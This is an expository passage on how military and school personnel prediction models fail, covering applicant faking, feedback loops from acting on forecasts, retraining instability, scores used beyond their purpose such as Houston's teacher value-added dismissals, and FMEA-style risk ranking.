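Questionnaires about motivation are especially prone to this problem because applicants can often guess which answers an employer wants. The US Army has used similar tools for decades. The U.S. Army Research Institute (1985) described two forms of the Military Applicant Profile, a questionnaire about applicants' lives that the Army was using to identify those likely to leave early.

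The institute later developed a personality questionnaire called the Assessment of Background and Life Experience. Wenger (2010) writes in *Expanding the Recruiting Market* that it predicted both performance and attrition, but that many applicants could work out the desirable answers. The institute therefore designed the Assessment of Individual Motivation (AIM) to measure the same traits while being harder to fake. Each question presents four statements, and the applicant picks the one that fits best and the one that fits least. This format prevents applicants from claiming every desirable trait at once, but they can still guess which one the Army values most.

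In the institute's research on AIM, recruits in the top tenth of scores left at about half the rate of those in the bottom tenth. The Army first meant to use AIM as an extra requirement, but recruiting became much harder in the late 1990s, so it used the questionnaire to admit more people. From 2000, a programme called GED Plus offered some applicants without a high school diploma the same enlistment incentives as graduates if they scored well enough on AIM. (The GED is a certificate people can earn by examination instead of a diploma.) The Army turned nobody away because of an AIM score alone, but applicants now had a reason to give the answers it wanted.

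In an invented example of faking, 500 of 1,000 recruits are motivated and 20% of them leave, while 40% of the other 500 leave. If everyone answers honestly, the motivated recruits get high scores and the others get low ones. Now suppose that 300 of the less motivated recruits learn to give the right answers.

| | Honest answers | 300 recruits fake |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits with high scores | 500 | 800 |
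| Share of them who leave | 20% | 27.5% |
| Recruits with low scores | 500 | 200 |
| Share of them who leave | 40% | 40% |

A high score has become a weaker sign of motivation, but a low score is as informative as before because few people fake one.

In April 2005 the Army introduced a revised screen for applicants without diplomas, the Tier Two Attrition Screen. Stars and Stripes' *DOD's screening system aims to find quality non-HS grads* (2006) described it as combining "a better motivation test" with minimum scores in mathematics and vocabulary and a limit on weight for height. In preliminary findings by Mark Young and Leonard White for the institute, 6.2% of recruits without diplomas who met the standard left within six months, compared with 10.3% of those who did not meet it and 5.6% of high school graduates. The AIM questionnaire was only one part of this screen, so the result does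 not show how well it worked by itself.

Wenger has more direct data, on people who took AIM as part of enlistment in fiscal years 2008 and 2009. GED-holders who scored in the lowest quarter or tenth had higher attrition than other GED-holders. The evidence of this pattern was weaker for people with ordinary diplomas and for those with no credential. Among homeschooled recruits, the relationship was small and not statistically significant once Wenger controlled for other characteristics.

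The Army used AIM operationally mainly for GED-holders, while homeschooled recruits and diploma graduates took it for research. If faking had made AIM useless, it should have failed most clearly among GED-holders. But the groups differ in many other ways, and some GED-holders may have enlisted only because they scored well. The results therefore suggest that AIM kept some validity when the scores mattered to applicants, but they do not show how much it lost. Measuring the loss would require comparing similar recruits tested before and after the scores began to matter.

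Concern about faking and coaching still influenced Army researchers' choice of the next questionnaire. *Expanded Enlistment Eligibility Metrics* (Knapp and Heffner, 2010) reports a study that gave AIM and several other measures to 8,103 new soldiers. The researchers had records of training and attrition for 7,599 of them, and extra tests and ratings for 1,194. They compared the measures on how much each added to the standard entrance test, differences between groups, susceptibility to faking and coaching, and the time it took. They preferred the Tailored Adaptive Personality Assessment System (TAPAS), partly because it was potentially harder to fake than AIM.

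Those soldiers had already joined the Army, so their answers could not affect whether it accepted them. The study therefore had the same limitation as research on AIM before GED Plus. To address this, the Army began an operational trial of TAPAS with applicants in autumn 2009.

*Optimizing Prediction of Attrition With the U.S. Army's Assessment of Individual Motivation* (2011) kept AIM but replaced the usual regression with decision trees and another classification method. A better method can find patterns that regression misses, but it cannot separate an honest applicant from a faker if the two give identical answers.

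### Full Power Navy

Managers can also change an outcome by acting on a prediction, which is often the purpose of making one. In February 2025, the US Navy launched a pilot program called Full Power Navy to keep sailors who might otherwise leave. According to Military Times, the Navy combines data from many systems to identify sailors who are deciding, or will soon decide, whether to leave. It then prompts commanders to ask these sailors what would persuade them to stay. The most common reason for leaving is location, so the solution may be a job near a sailor's home town.

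Rear Admiral Jeffrey Heames, assistant commander of Navy Personnel Command, told Military Times that the programme had "converted" 3,300 sailors who had begun the process of leaving. He also said that 20% more people in the target group, sailors with five to 20 years of service in high-need specialties, were choosing to stay. The Military Times report does not specify the baseline for that increase, or whether 20% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If 50 of every 100 such sailors used to stay, 60 would now stay on the first reading and 70 on the second. The report also gives no comparison figures for similar sailors whose commanders did not get a prompt.

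Without such a group, other causes could explain some of the increase. Retention was already high across the service, and the Navy met more than 99% of its reenlistment goals in 2025, according to Military Times' *Navy may shorten some at-sea tours to aid retention* (2026). The Navy was also giving senior enlisted sailors more choice over their jobs. Some of the 3,300 would probably have changed their minds anyway, since people withdraw resignations without any programme.

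MyNavy HR, the Navy's personnel website, reports that between January 2025 and April 2026 staff created 124,650 cases for 120,484 sailors and retained more than 3,600 of those sailors. That is about 3% of the sailors with cases, though the Navy says that commanders kept thousands more through mentoring. Staff opened cases in bulk for sailors nearing the end of their contracts, so a case was not a forecast that a particular sailor would leave. Most cases ended in a reenlistment or extension, but many of these sailors may never have planned to leave. Because nearly everyone at this stage had a case, there were few similar sailors without one to compare them with.

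The Navy has since replaced this process because it produced duplicate cases, routing errors and too much paperwork. Sailors or their commands now ask for help themselves. This will make before-and-after comparisons harder, because sailors who ask for help may be more willing to stay than those who don't.

Claims about related tools have the same weakness. DefenseScoop's *Navy looking to expand AI-enabled pilot for talent management* (2026) quotes a claim that a job-matching tool raised the number of sailors staying for a second term by 40%. Heames told Military Times that sailors who are emailed job recommendations by another system, Project Compass, submit an average of three applications, compared with two for sailors who aren't. The second claim at least compares two groups, but the difference shows the effect of the emails only if the groups were alike to begin with.

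### When help hides a correct warning

Suppose a model flags 100 sailors as likely to leave. Without help, 60 of them would leave. Their commanders talk to all 100, and the help they offer persuades 20 of the 60 to stay.

| Of the 100 flagged sailors | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Leave | 60 | 40 |
| Stay | 40 | 60 |
| Precision of the flag | 60% | 40% |

The Navy would observe only the right-hand column, which shows 60 apparent false alarms. Twenty of these would be correct warnings about people who stayed because they were helped. An analyst who judged the model by its observed precision would conclude that it had got worse, and that precision would fall further if the help retained more people.

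Y(0) is what a person would do without help, and Y(1) is what the same person would do with it. The model was right about Y(0), but the records contain Y(1). Nobody can observe both for one person, so we cannot tell which people are the 20 successes and which are the 40 who would have stayed anyway. Fybish and Susnjak describe the same effect in hospitals, where a warning that a patient is likely to return leads to follow-up care that prevents the return. They classify it as concept shift.

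A flag can also cause the departure it predicts. If a commander gives the best training places to other sailors because a flagged one is "leaving anyway", the flagged sailor has more reason to go. Suppose only 40 of the 100 flagged sailors would have left, but this treatment drives out another 20. The observed precision is then 60%, the same as if 60 would have left anyway and nobody had acted on the flags.

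Random assignment can recover the missing information. The Navy could choose 50 of the 100 flagged sailors by lottery and offer help only to them. On average, 20 of the 50 sailors offered help would leave (40%), compared with 30 of the other 50 (60%). The group not offered help shows that the forecast was right, and the difference of 20 percentage points is the effect of the help. With so few people, the 95% margin of error on that difference is about 19 points either way, so the trial could barely distinguish the effect from zero. With 500 people in each group, the margin falls to about six points.

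A record of who received help is a substitute that is easier to obtain, but analysts need to know how commanders chose whom to help. Suppose commanders help only the 50 sailors who seem easiest to persuade, and this reduces the number of them who leave from 20 to ten. Of the other 50, who get no help, 40 leave. Comparing the two groups' departure rates, 20% and 80%, suggests that help cut departures by 60 percentage points, when it really cut them by 20, from 40% to 20%. As with selective labels, analysts can correct for this only if the files record whatever commanders based their choice on. The correction also fails if every flagged sailor gets help, because there are then no records of what happens without it.

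A lottery is open to the ethical objection that it withholds help from people who might benefit. The objection is weaker when help is scarce, and the Navy does not have enough desirable jobs to offer one to everybody. A lottery may then be fairer than letting commanders choose. The Navy could also randomise the order in which sailors get help, so that those who wait form a temporary comparison group. Keeping the holdout small limits the harm. In this example, leaving 100 of 1,000 flagged sailors without help would lead to about 20 extra departures.

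Withholding help is much harder to justify if the flag concerns suicide or violence. An institution can instead give everyone the standard help and randomly offer some people an additional kind. This shows how much the additional help adds, but not what the risk would be without any help. Service members also have less freedom than civilians to refuse to join a trial, so their commanders should not decide whether the trial is acceptable.

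### Decisions that become training data

Analysts often retrain a model on the records that managers create by acting on it. Some people are missing from those records altogether, as the Bs are when the school admits only As.

Retraining on the outcomes of people who received help causes a different problem. In the Navy example, a model retrained on the new records would lower the flagged sailors' scores from 60% to 40%. If commanders help only sailors who score at least 50%, nobody in this group would get help, and 60% would leave. The next retraining would raise their scores back to 60%, help would resume, and the cycle would repeat. Under this rule, no score for the group stays correct once commanders act on it.

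Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that arise from its own use produces the same model. They proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable model under certain conditions, chiefly that the data distribution D(θ) does not change too sharply when the model's parameters θ change. The 50% threshold breaks this condition, because a tiny change in score can move the departure rate by 20 percentage points.

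Suppose instead that the amount of help rises gradually with the score θ, so that the share who leave is

60% − θ/3.

A score of 60% still leads to 40% leaving. With repeated retraining, the scores go from 60% to 40%, 46.7%, 44.4% and 45.2%, and settle at 45%. At that score, 45% leave, so the forecast is correct. But it predicts how many will leave with the usual help, and planners who want to know how many would leave if the programme ended still need the original 60% figure.

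A stable model can also lead to bad results. Researchers define the performative risk of a model as

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

Here z is a person's record, ℓ is the penalty for a wrong prediction, and E is the average. The model with the lowest performative risk is the most accurate one on the data its own use creates. Suppose instructors coach any group with a score of at least 50% and drop any group with a score below 10%. The table shows three possible scores for the Bs. The penalty is the average squared difference between score and result, where a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

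| Score for Bs | What instructors do | Bs who pass | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Drop them from the course | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | Teach them as usual | 40% | 0.24 |
| 70% | Coach them | 70% | 0.21 |

All three scores are stable, because each correctly predicts the pass rate it causes. Retraining from the original records would keep the score at 40% and would never reveal that coaching works. Minimising the error would be even worse, because the most accurate score is the one that makes every B fail. Fybish and Susnjak describe a version in which a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw treatment because of the prediction, and the patient dies.

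The school could choose the model that leads to the results it wants, which here means the one that gives Bs a score of 70%. Fybish and Susnjak summarise Khosrowi's objection that people may stop believing a model's predictions if values shape it in this way. But Khosrowi is also dissatisfied with the alternative, counteracting the effects of predictions, because this can lose the predictions' benefits. The school could avoid the problem by keeping the forecast separate from the decision and testing coaching directly.

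Retraining can also conceal errors when a model predicts human judgements, as AutoCSL did. Suppose a model gives an evaluation 5 points when a reviewer working alone would give it 3. If reviewers see the model's score and move halfway towards it, they record a 4. The retrained model gives a 4, reviewers then record 3.5, and the error gradually disappears. If reviewers copy the model's score instead, it stays at 5 after every retraining, and the perfect match between the model's scores and the reviewers' hides the error.

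*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) reviews a related result, that retraining converges if earlier models generated only a small enough part of the new training data. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proved that retraining can converge even when a model strongly influences what it predicts, provided that some part of the outcome does not depend on the model. He calls this part a stable signal. With a suitable penalty on large weights, repeated retraining converges to the direction of that signal. In a personnel model, the relative weights of the predictors would then become right, although the predicted totals could still be wrong.

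In the reviewing example, the stable signal is each reviewer's own reading of the evaluation, which is lost if reviewers only copy the model's score. An institution can preserve it by having reviewers score a random sample of files without seeing the model's score. Those scores would also give a fairer measure of how well the reviewers and the model agree.

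## Use beyond the stated purpose

A model can stay accurate and still lead to bad decisions if an institution uses its scores for something new. Suppose As and Bs in the course example pass at 70% and 40%, as the model predicts. The school sets up a preparatory class with 50 places and offers them to Bs because their scores are low. The class raises a B's chance of passing from 40% to 45%, so the school gains two or three graduates. Offering the places to As instead would have raised their chance from 70% to 90%, for a gain of ten. The scores correctly predicted who would pass without the class, but nobody had tested whether they predicted who would benefit from it.

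For this reason, testing specialists speak of the validity of a particular use of a score, not the validity of a test. Three professional bodies, including the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), publish the main American guide, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. The 2014 edition tells developers to specify the interpretation and population a test is meant for. Anyone who uses the scores in another way has to justify the new use, with new evidence if necessary. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, this edition covers workplace tests more fully than its predecessor. A revision is under way (AERA, *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards*, 2024).

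These duties still apply when an employer calls a test an algorithm. SIOP (2024), the professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, stated that its principles for selection procedures also apply to AI tools used in hiring and promotion.

Institutions commonly put personnel scores to four kinds of new use. They may apply a group forecast to individuals, penalise people with a tool meant to help them, score a different population, or treat a prediction as an explanation.

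### From a staffing total to one officer

The Army's retention model, RPM-A, is an example of how much it matters whether a forecast is about a group or a person. Gelder and colleagues tested how well its September 2019 forecasts predicted which officers would still be serving in September 2022. They counted an officer as forecast to leave if the model put the officer's chance of staying below 50%. The results below are for the version that used central personnel records and economic data.

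| | Left | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast to leave | 7,217 | 2,300 | 9,517 |
| Forecast to stay | 12,111 | 56,797 | 68,908 |
| Total | 19,328 | 59,097 | 78,425 |

The model's predictions were correct for 81.6% of officers. Predicting that everyone would stay would have been correct for 75.4%, about six percentage points fewer. Of the officers the model predicted would leave, 24% stayed, and it failed to identify 63% of those who left.

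A planner who counted the officers forecast to leave would expect 9,517 departures, less than half the actual 19,328. It is better to add up every officer's predicted probability of leaving. Of the officers forecast to stay, 17.6% left, as did 75.8% of those forecast to leave. If the model's average probability for each group had matched these rates, the probabilities would have added up to exactly 19,328, even though the model misclassified 14,411 officers. The error counts don't show whether the model's real total was that accurate.

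Totals become less reliable as groups get smaller. If officers leave independently of one another at the average rate, chance typically moves the total for all 78,425 by about 120, which is less than 1% of the departures. In a specialty with 50 officers, about 12 would leave, and chance would typically move that number by three, or a quarter. For one officer, there are no other errors to offset a wrong forecast. (Something that affects everyone at once, such as a recession, can make even the largest total wrong.)

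Suppose the Army had used the same forecasts to decide whom to send to graduate school, and had refused anyone it expected to leave. It would have turned down any of the 2,300 who applied and then stayed, while the 12,111 undetected leavers would have remained eligible. An accurate staffing total would not have helped the officers who lost a place.

The RPM-A presentation warns that "using forecasts for individual-level career management is risky". It says that the model may not be accurate enough, and that even a perfectly accurate model would raise concerns about ethics, fairness and unintended incentives. For example, if the Army gave the best schooling to officers with high predicted retention, officers who were thinking of leaving would have a reason to hide it.

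### From an offer of help to a penalty

A flag that only prompts an offer of help, as in the Full Power Navy pilot, arguably needs less certainty than one that leads to a penalty, since an unjustified penalty can damage a career and an unnecessary conversation only wastes an hour.

Some invented costs show how far apart the two standards can be. Suppose that a conversation costs $100 of staff time and persuades one in ten of the officers who would otherwise leave, and that keeping an officer is worth $50,000. If p is the officer's chance of leaving, the conversation is worthwhile when

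p × 0.1 × $50,000 > $100,

which means when p is above 2%. Suppose instead that the Army refuses someone a place at a school. It saves $20,000 if the officer would have left and loses $80,000 if the officer would have stayed. Refusal is worthwhile only when

p × $20,000 > (1 − p) × $80,000,

which means when p is above 80%. About 76% of the officers whom RPM-A expected to leave did so. Under these assumptions, refusing all 9,517 of them would have cost the Army about $40 million more than it saved, before counting any harm to the officers.

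The argument for a lower standard holds only if the flag does nothing except prompt the offer. If the flag stays in a file where a commander can read it, it may later count against the person. People who don't get an offer also lose out, especially if the help is valuable.

*Legal, Moral, and Ethical Implications of Machine Learning for Personnel Management* (Gelder, Lockwood and colleagues, 2023) explores these differences through four fictional cases involving realistic technology.

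| Fictional case | What the model estimates | What the estimate affects | Who bears the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training slots | How many Air Force reservists and Guard members will leave each specialty | How many training places the service pays for | Mainly the service, through empty places or unfilled jobs |
| Retention | Which Army officers are likely to leave within two years | Who gets a bonus and a chance at a funded master's degree | Officers with equally good records who get no offer |
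| Special forces | Which Marines are likely to complete selection and training | Whom recruiters approach | Suitable Marines whom nobody approaches |
| Promotion | Whether a captain will do well at the next rank, qualify for command and stay five more years | What a promotion board reads | Officers the board passes over |

In the fictional retention case, a captain who has told only her parents that she plans to leave receives an unexpected offer by email. Staff at Human Resources Command chose her by combining the model's forecast with her record and the Army's need for her skills. The Army keeps the programme quiet because high performers who seem likely to stay might resent it. Some Army leaders think secrecy will make the resentment worse when people find out. Others worry that officers would pretend to be leaving if they knew how the Army chose who gets an offer.

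The fictional promotion board sees a similar forecast, which estimates each captain's chance of staying another five years. If an officer's chance of staying is low, one office could therefore offer the officer a bonus while another denies the same officer a promotion.

Since 2013, Pentagon policy has allowed promotion boards to consider "automated computer summaries" of an officer's record. Gelder and colleagues question whether that permission covers a forecast based on what happened to other officers. They also warn that giving too much weight to projected performance could shut out talented people with unusual backgrounds before they can prove themselves.

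### From one population to another

RPM-A's error counts come from officers. In 2023, IDA also had a model for the whole Army, but Gelder and colleagues noted that it used more limited data. The officer results don't show how often the whole-Army model is wrong about enlisted soldiers, so an institution that wants to use it for them needs separate results, even if both models share the same code.

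The fictional special forces case shows how a tool can gradually come to be used on a new population. Recruiters for the Marine Raiders, an elite unit, used to look for candidates mainly in a few specialties, such as reconnaissance. Their new model is trained on past candidates but scores Marines across the whole Corps. Some of those Marines have strengths that the model can't measure because few people like them tried out. The recruiters mainly approach people whose predicted chance of success is at least 75%, though they still consider others. The share who complete the process rises from 20% to 45%.

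The leaders in the story then consider letting Marines with a score above 95% skip the first stage of selection. This would be a new use as well as a new population. When the score is used only for recruiting, a weak candidate with a mistakenly high score still faces a demanding test and will probably fail it. If the score replaces the test, that candidate goes straight to the final course. The model also learned from people who had completed the first stage and may have gained skills and formed bonds there, so its past accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would work for people who skip that stage.

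Even the invented results would justify a check before anyone relied on a score of 95%. If Marines with scores of 75% or more passed as often as predicted, and the others passed at the old rate of 20%, then at most 45% of the new group could have scored 75% or more. If more did, the model was overconfident.

### From prediction to explanation

RPM-A predicts whether an officer will still be serving, regardless of the reason for any departure. Its developers grouped departures into categories that included retirement, involuntary release, misconduct, parenthood, disability and death. A commander who reads a low retention score as a sign of disloyalty is therefore treating several different events as if they shared one motive.

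The model's most useful predictors are also easy to misread. Gelder and colleagues listed the officer's assigned unit among the top predictors for both the first year and the third. A unit can have high predicted losses because many of its officers are near the end of their service obligation, and a general could wrongly conclude that it has a bad commander. Suppose officers near that point leave at 30% a year and others leave at 5%, whoever commands them. A unit with 60 officers near that point and 40 others will lose 20 people in a year, twice as many as a unit with 20 near that point and 80 others.

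The RPM-A dashboard, where Army staff view the forecasts, can list the characteristics associated with leaving, which helps the Army decide where to investigate. But RPM-A can't identify causes. To blame a commander, the Army would need to compare similar officers under different commanders and then find out why their decisions to stay or leave differed.

### The Houston teachers' lawsuit

Houston's school district used statistical scores to dismiss teachers. The scores were estimates of teachers' past results, not forecasts, but the district still had to show that they could support the decisions it based on them.

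From 2011 to 2015, the district used the Educational Value-Added Assessment System (EVAAS), proprietary software from SAS. According to the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, a teacher's score compared the growth in their students' test results with the state average for the same grade or course. Dividing that score by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, gave an index. Teachers with an index below −2 got the lowest of five ratings, which meant their students had fallen "substantially short" of expected growth.

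The index does not measure how far a teacher's students fell below average. A teacher whose students were two points below average, with a standard error of 0.9, would have an index of −2.2 and the lowest rating. A teacher whose students were three points below average, with a standard error of 2, would have an index of −1.5 and a better rating. If 1,000 teachers were all exactly average and the errors followed a bell curve, about 23 would still have an index below −2 each year by chance.

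At first, the score was one part of a teacher's appraisal. In 2012 the district made low value-added results a ground for not renewing a contract. It also set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. It reported that 20% to 25% of those teachers left in each of the three school years from 2011 to 2014. The district maintained that it had not dismissed anyone on scores alone, but the court found evidence that it had. Letters to four teachers, for example, gave a lack of student progress as the reason.

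The teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers (Education Week, 2017). In May 2017 the court let one of their claims proceed, that the district had denied them due process, which requires a fair procedure before taking away a legally protected job. Teachers had no way to check their scores. SAS kept its code secret, the district didn't audit the results, and the teachers' expert witness could not reproduce them despite having much more access than a teacher had. The district also admitted that it would not promptly correct a known mistake. Changing one teacher's data meant paying to reanalyze the whole district's data, which could change every other teacher's score. The judge wrote that SAS could keep its trade secrets and that the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy.

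The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection to the goal of employing effective teachers. The legal test for that connection is very lenient, and the judge accepted that governments may use "blunt tools". One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores correlated with effectiveness, if effectiveness meant raising test results.

The ruling therefore did not decide whether EVAAS measured teaching well. When the judge discussed accuracy under the due process claim, he meant only whether SAS had calculated a score correctly from the right data. The two sides settled that October, so no trial resolved the disputed facts. The American Federation of Teachers, the national union on the teachers' side of the case, said the settlement effectively ended dismissals based on value-added scores, because the district had no contractor willing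 or able to meet the court's standards.

### How the scope of a score grows

Institutions rarely turn a planning tool into a disciplinary one in a single decision. The Houston district first adopted the scores for appraisals and later changed its contract policy. IDA's retention model has also gained new uses. By 2023, according to Gelder and colleagues, related work included planning training places for the Air National Guard, identifying what correlated with promotion in the Navy and estimating the effects of past military pay. These may all be good uses, but the officer test does not directly support any of them.

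Dashboards make it easier to use group forecasts for individuals. RPM-A's dashboard lets staff choose whose forecasts to add up. Suppose a dashboard with this feature predicts 3.1 departures from a group of 11, and a user then removes one officer and sees the total fall to 2.3. That officer's predicted chance of leaving must be 80%. A minimum group size of ten would not prevent this, because both groups meet it. The software would also have to block pairs of requests that differ by only a few people, or round the totals.

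Copying a score can leave behind the information needed to interpret it. An analyst who pastes a list of likely leavers into a spreadsheet may omit the date and the warning about applying the scores to individuals. A year later, some officers on the list will have signed up for further service, but the spreadsheet will still show them as likely to leave.

Scores can also influence other measures that are supposed to be independent of them. The Houston teachers alleged that supervisors had to match their ratings of classroom teaching to EVAAS scores. The district denied having such a policy, and the court found that the evidence did not settle the question. If supervisors did this, a teacher with a low score would also have a low classroom rating, and the district would appear to have two pieces of evidence when it had only one.

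A threshold can also spread from one use to another. At a 50% threshold, RPM-A's one-year forecasts of departure were right about 90% of the time, but its three-year forecasts were right only 76% of the time. An office that had seen the one-year results and borrowed the three-year list would expect one false alarm in ten and get almost one in four. According to the presentation, other thresholds may suit particular uses better. An office that is planning conversations might choose a lower threshold to reach more of the people who will leave, but passing its longer list to an office that allocates school places would do harm.

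### What a statement of purpose must contain

A usable statement of a model's purpose is specific enough for someone outside the project to tell whether a proposed use is allowed. Saying that a model will "support retention decisions" rules out almost nothing, since it could cover both offering a bonus and refusing a promotion. The entries in this table are for an invented model that resembles RPM-A.

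| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision and decision-maker | The personnel command decides how many officers to train for each specialty |
| Population | Active-duty officers in specialties with at least four years of records |
| Outcome and period | Leaves active duty for any reason within three years |
| Form of the output | Summed probabilities for groups of at least 50, with no individual scores and no threshold |
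| Evidence | Error in the forecast total for each specialty in a past three-year test, compared with the error from using past averages |
| Prohibited uses | Promotion, schooling, discipline, retention offers and judging commanders |
| Access and storage | Planning staff only, who delete individual scores when the next forecast arrives |
| Responsibility | A named official, who must approve any new use in writing |

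The evidence for a model has to match the form of its output. Evaluating this model requires a test of its forecast totals, and an accuracy of 81.6% for individuals would not replace that test. Evaluating a model that flags people would instead require measuring its false alarms and missed cases at the threshold the institution plans to use.

Gelder and colleagues advise developers to ask why an institution collected each kind of data and whether it restricted later use. IDA keeps separate administrative and research versions of RPM-A, and the research version includes restricted data. A cut-down version of the model with 28 inputs includes race, ethnicity and gender. Using these characteristics to forecast a total is easier to defend than using them to decide one officer's future, and the legal risks also differ.

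If scores affect individuals, the statement also needs an entry on how a person can see the data behind a score, challenge it and have errors corrected before the decision takes effect. Houston's teachers could see a list of the students linked to them and a general description of the method, but that was not enough to find a mistake. The institution has to settle this before signing a contract, because it may have no right to the supplier's code or data afterwards.

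No list of prohibited uses can be complete, so the statement should forbid any use it doesn't mention until someone has tested that use. If the office that runs graduate schooling asked for the names of officers likely to leave, the responsible official would have to refuse or commission a test for that purpose. The test would cover officers who apply for graduate school, measure how many of those forecast to leave would have stayed, and compare the forecasts with simpler safeguards, such as requiring graduates to serve for a fixed period.

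## Classifying the risks

When a model's results get worse, an institution first has to find out what changed, because the remedy depends on the cause. For example, reweighting old records may correct for a different mix of people, but not for a new syllabus or an easier entry test.

| What changed | First visible sign | Who is likely to notice | Likely harm | First control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
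| The people | Files with rare or new values, such as a new career field | Analysts preparing the data | Wrong totals, and rejection of capable people with unusual careers | Send unfamiliar cases to human reviewers |
| The link to the outcome | People with familiar files do better or worse than predicted | Instructors and commanders | The wrong people chosen, often for years | Compare predictions with results for each new group |
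| The measurement | A field's average jumps on the date of a new form or test | Database staff | Different scores for people who have not changed | Label each value with its version, and block unfamiliar versions |
| The response to the score | Answers or reports become more alike, or warnings look like false alarms | Recruiters, raters and commanders | Rewards for faking, or the end of help that was working | Keep a comparison group or a sample of unaided judgements |
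| The use | An office outside the stated purpose asks for names or scores | The official responsible for the model | Penalties based on untested evidence | Forbid any use that nobody has tested |

Analysts can spot new kinds of people and new forms from a model's data alone. They depend on colleagues to notice the other failures. For example, an instructor may see strong candidates struggling with a new syllabus.

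The next table rates the same failures for a model that screens people for promotion. The ratings are rough judgements and would change if the model were used for something else.

| What changed | Severity | Can the institution undo the harm? | Ease of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The people | Moderate | Partly, if rejected people can compete again | Easy if the files record the difference, otherwise hard |
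| The link to the outcome | High | Rarely, because results arrive after careers have moved on | Hard |
| The measurement | Moderate | Usually, if it kept the original records | Usually easy |
| The response to the score | Moderate | Partly, but the altered records remain in the data | Hard |
| The use | High | Rarely, once someone has lost a job or promotion | Easy if the new user asks permission, hard if the scores circulate |

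Measurement faults are usually easy to see, but the misnormed entrance test of 1976 stayed in use for more than four years.

It makes sense to check measurement first, because comparing this year's people or results with last year's is meaningless if the fields have changed. Some cases still fit more than one row, such as AutoCSL's omission of military intelligence officers, which the Army blamed on raters' wording. Adding older records would help if the training data held too few reports from that branch, but could make the problem worse if raters had changed their wording. The Army has not published enough to show which explanation is right.

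### Failure mode and effects analysis

An institution can't guard equally against everything in these tables. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is a common method for deciding what to deal with first. Engineers developed it for the US military in the late 1940s, and carmakers later adopted it. A team lists the ways a system could fail (the failure modes) and the consequences of each (the effects). It then rates every failure from 1 to 10 on three scales, where 10 is worst, and multiplies the ratings:

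risk priority number = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection.

The team starts with the highest number, adds a control and rates that failure again.

MeriTalk reported on an Army pilot for noncommissioned officer promotion boards. Suppose a team rates three possible failures of a hypothetical tool like the one in that pilot.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of detection | Product |
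|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool misreads a new evaluation form | 4 | 6 | 3 | 72 |
| It wrongly screens out soldiers in a new specialty | 6 | 4 | 7 | 168 |
| Another office uses its scores to choose whom to discharge | 9 | 2 | 8 | 144 |

The team would begin with the new specialty, but the ratings behind that choice are ranks. They show that a severity of 9 is worse than a 6 but not how much worse, yet multiplying them treats the 9 as exactly one and a half times as severe.

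| Failure | Harm if it happens | Chance in a year | Chance that nobody catches it in time | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread form | $0.5 million | 50% | 30% | $75,000 |
| New specialty | $1 million | 20% | 70% | $140,000 |
| Use for discharges | $20 million | 5% | 80% | $800,000 |

Using the scores for discharges now looks like almost six times as large a risk as the problem with the new specialty. The harms differ by a factor of 20, although the two severity ratings differ by half.

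The ranking also depends on the arbitrary numbers the team chooses. If the team had scored the discharge failure 10 for severity and 9 for difficulty of detection, the three failures would still be in the same order on every scale, but the discharge failure's product would be 10 × 2 × 9 = 180, and it would move to first place.

A control can make a serious risk look minor. Suppose a new approval step lowers the discharge failure's difficulty of detection from 8 to 4, and its chance of going unnoticed from 80% to 40%. Its product falls to 72, the same as the misread form's, but its expected loss is still $400,000 a year, compared with $75,000 for the misread form.

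In their joint handbook of 2019, the American and German car industry associations stopped multiplying the ratings together. They instead used a table that assigns a high, medium or low priority to each combination of ratings and gives most weight to severity. A personnel office could likewise require a control for any failure that could wrongly end a career, however low the product of its ratings. Estimates of expected loss help classify the other failures, but they are often guesses, and a monetary total does little to show whether the same group bears the loss each time.

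### What four schemes would catch

FMEA covers only the failures a team thinks of. Several organisations have published more general schemes, which can prompt a team to consider others.

RAND's *Safe Use of Machine Learning for Air Force Human Resource Management* treats a model as safe if it is accurate, fair and explainable. The researchers applied their framework for measuring and improving safety to models for officer promotion and education boards.

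The course model illustrates each test. It is slightly more accurate than predicting that everyone passes, and it is easy to explain because the score depends only on the candidate's group. Whether it is fair depends on how fairness is defined. It is calibrated for both groups, but at a threshold of 50% the school turns away every capable candidate in group B. Lowering the threshold to 30% admits them but makes the model no more accurate than predicting that everyone passes.

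Gelder and colleagues note that it is mathematically impossible to close every such gap at once, so an institution has to choose which gap matters most to close. Cabreros, Snoke and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Equitable Decisionmaking for the Department of Defense*, recommended that the department state its equity goals more concretely, using definitions from research on algorithms. They did not think leaving decisions entirely to people would be better, because an institution can audit and constrain an algorithm more easily than human judgement.

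Tests before deployment can't detect later changes. The course model's test results would have been the same the day before the new syllabus began as a year earlier. RAND's second idea, a scale of stakes and model influence, limits the damage from such a change. The Air Force could let a model summarise reports for a promotion board, where the stakes are high but the model has little influence. It could also let a score decide who gets a place on a short course, where the model has great influence but the stakes are lower. Schulker and colleagues advised raising either the influence or the stakes gradually, and publishing acceptable limits for the safety measures in each class of use.

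With such limits in place, an office that wanted to use a retention score to refuse schooling instead of offering help would face a stricter test. The limits work only if the office reports the new use. AutoCSL started high on both scales because, beginning with the first list, it determined most of the invitations to compete for battalion command.

IDA's scheme lists questions for four stages of a project: planning, data selection, design and implementation. The planning questions include whether another approach would work better than a machine learning prediction. Later questions cover how reliable the data are, whether developers can replace one faulty component without rebuilding the rest, and how the institution will monitor the model's use. Gelder and colleagues also suggest introducing a model in steps and setting up a body to oversee it, because the model's predictive power can decline.

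One suggestion is to keep a set of test cases that the model should classify in a known way. These cases would reveal a software update that splits words differently, because their scores would change, but not the new syllabus, because the stored candidates would still get the expected scores.

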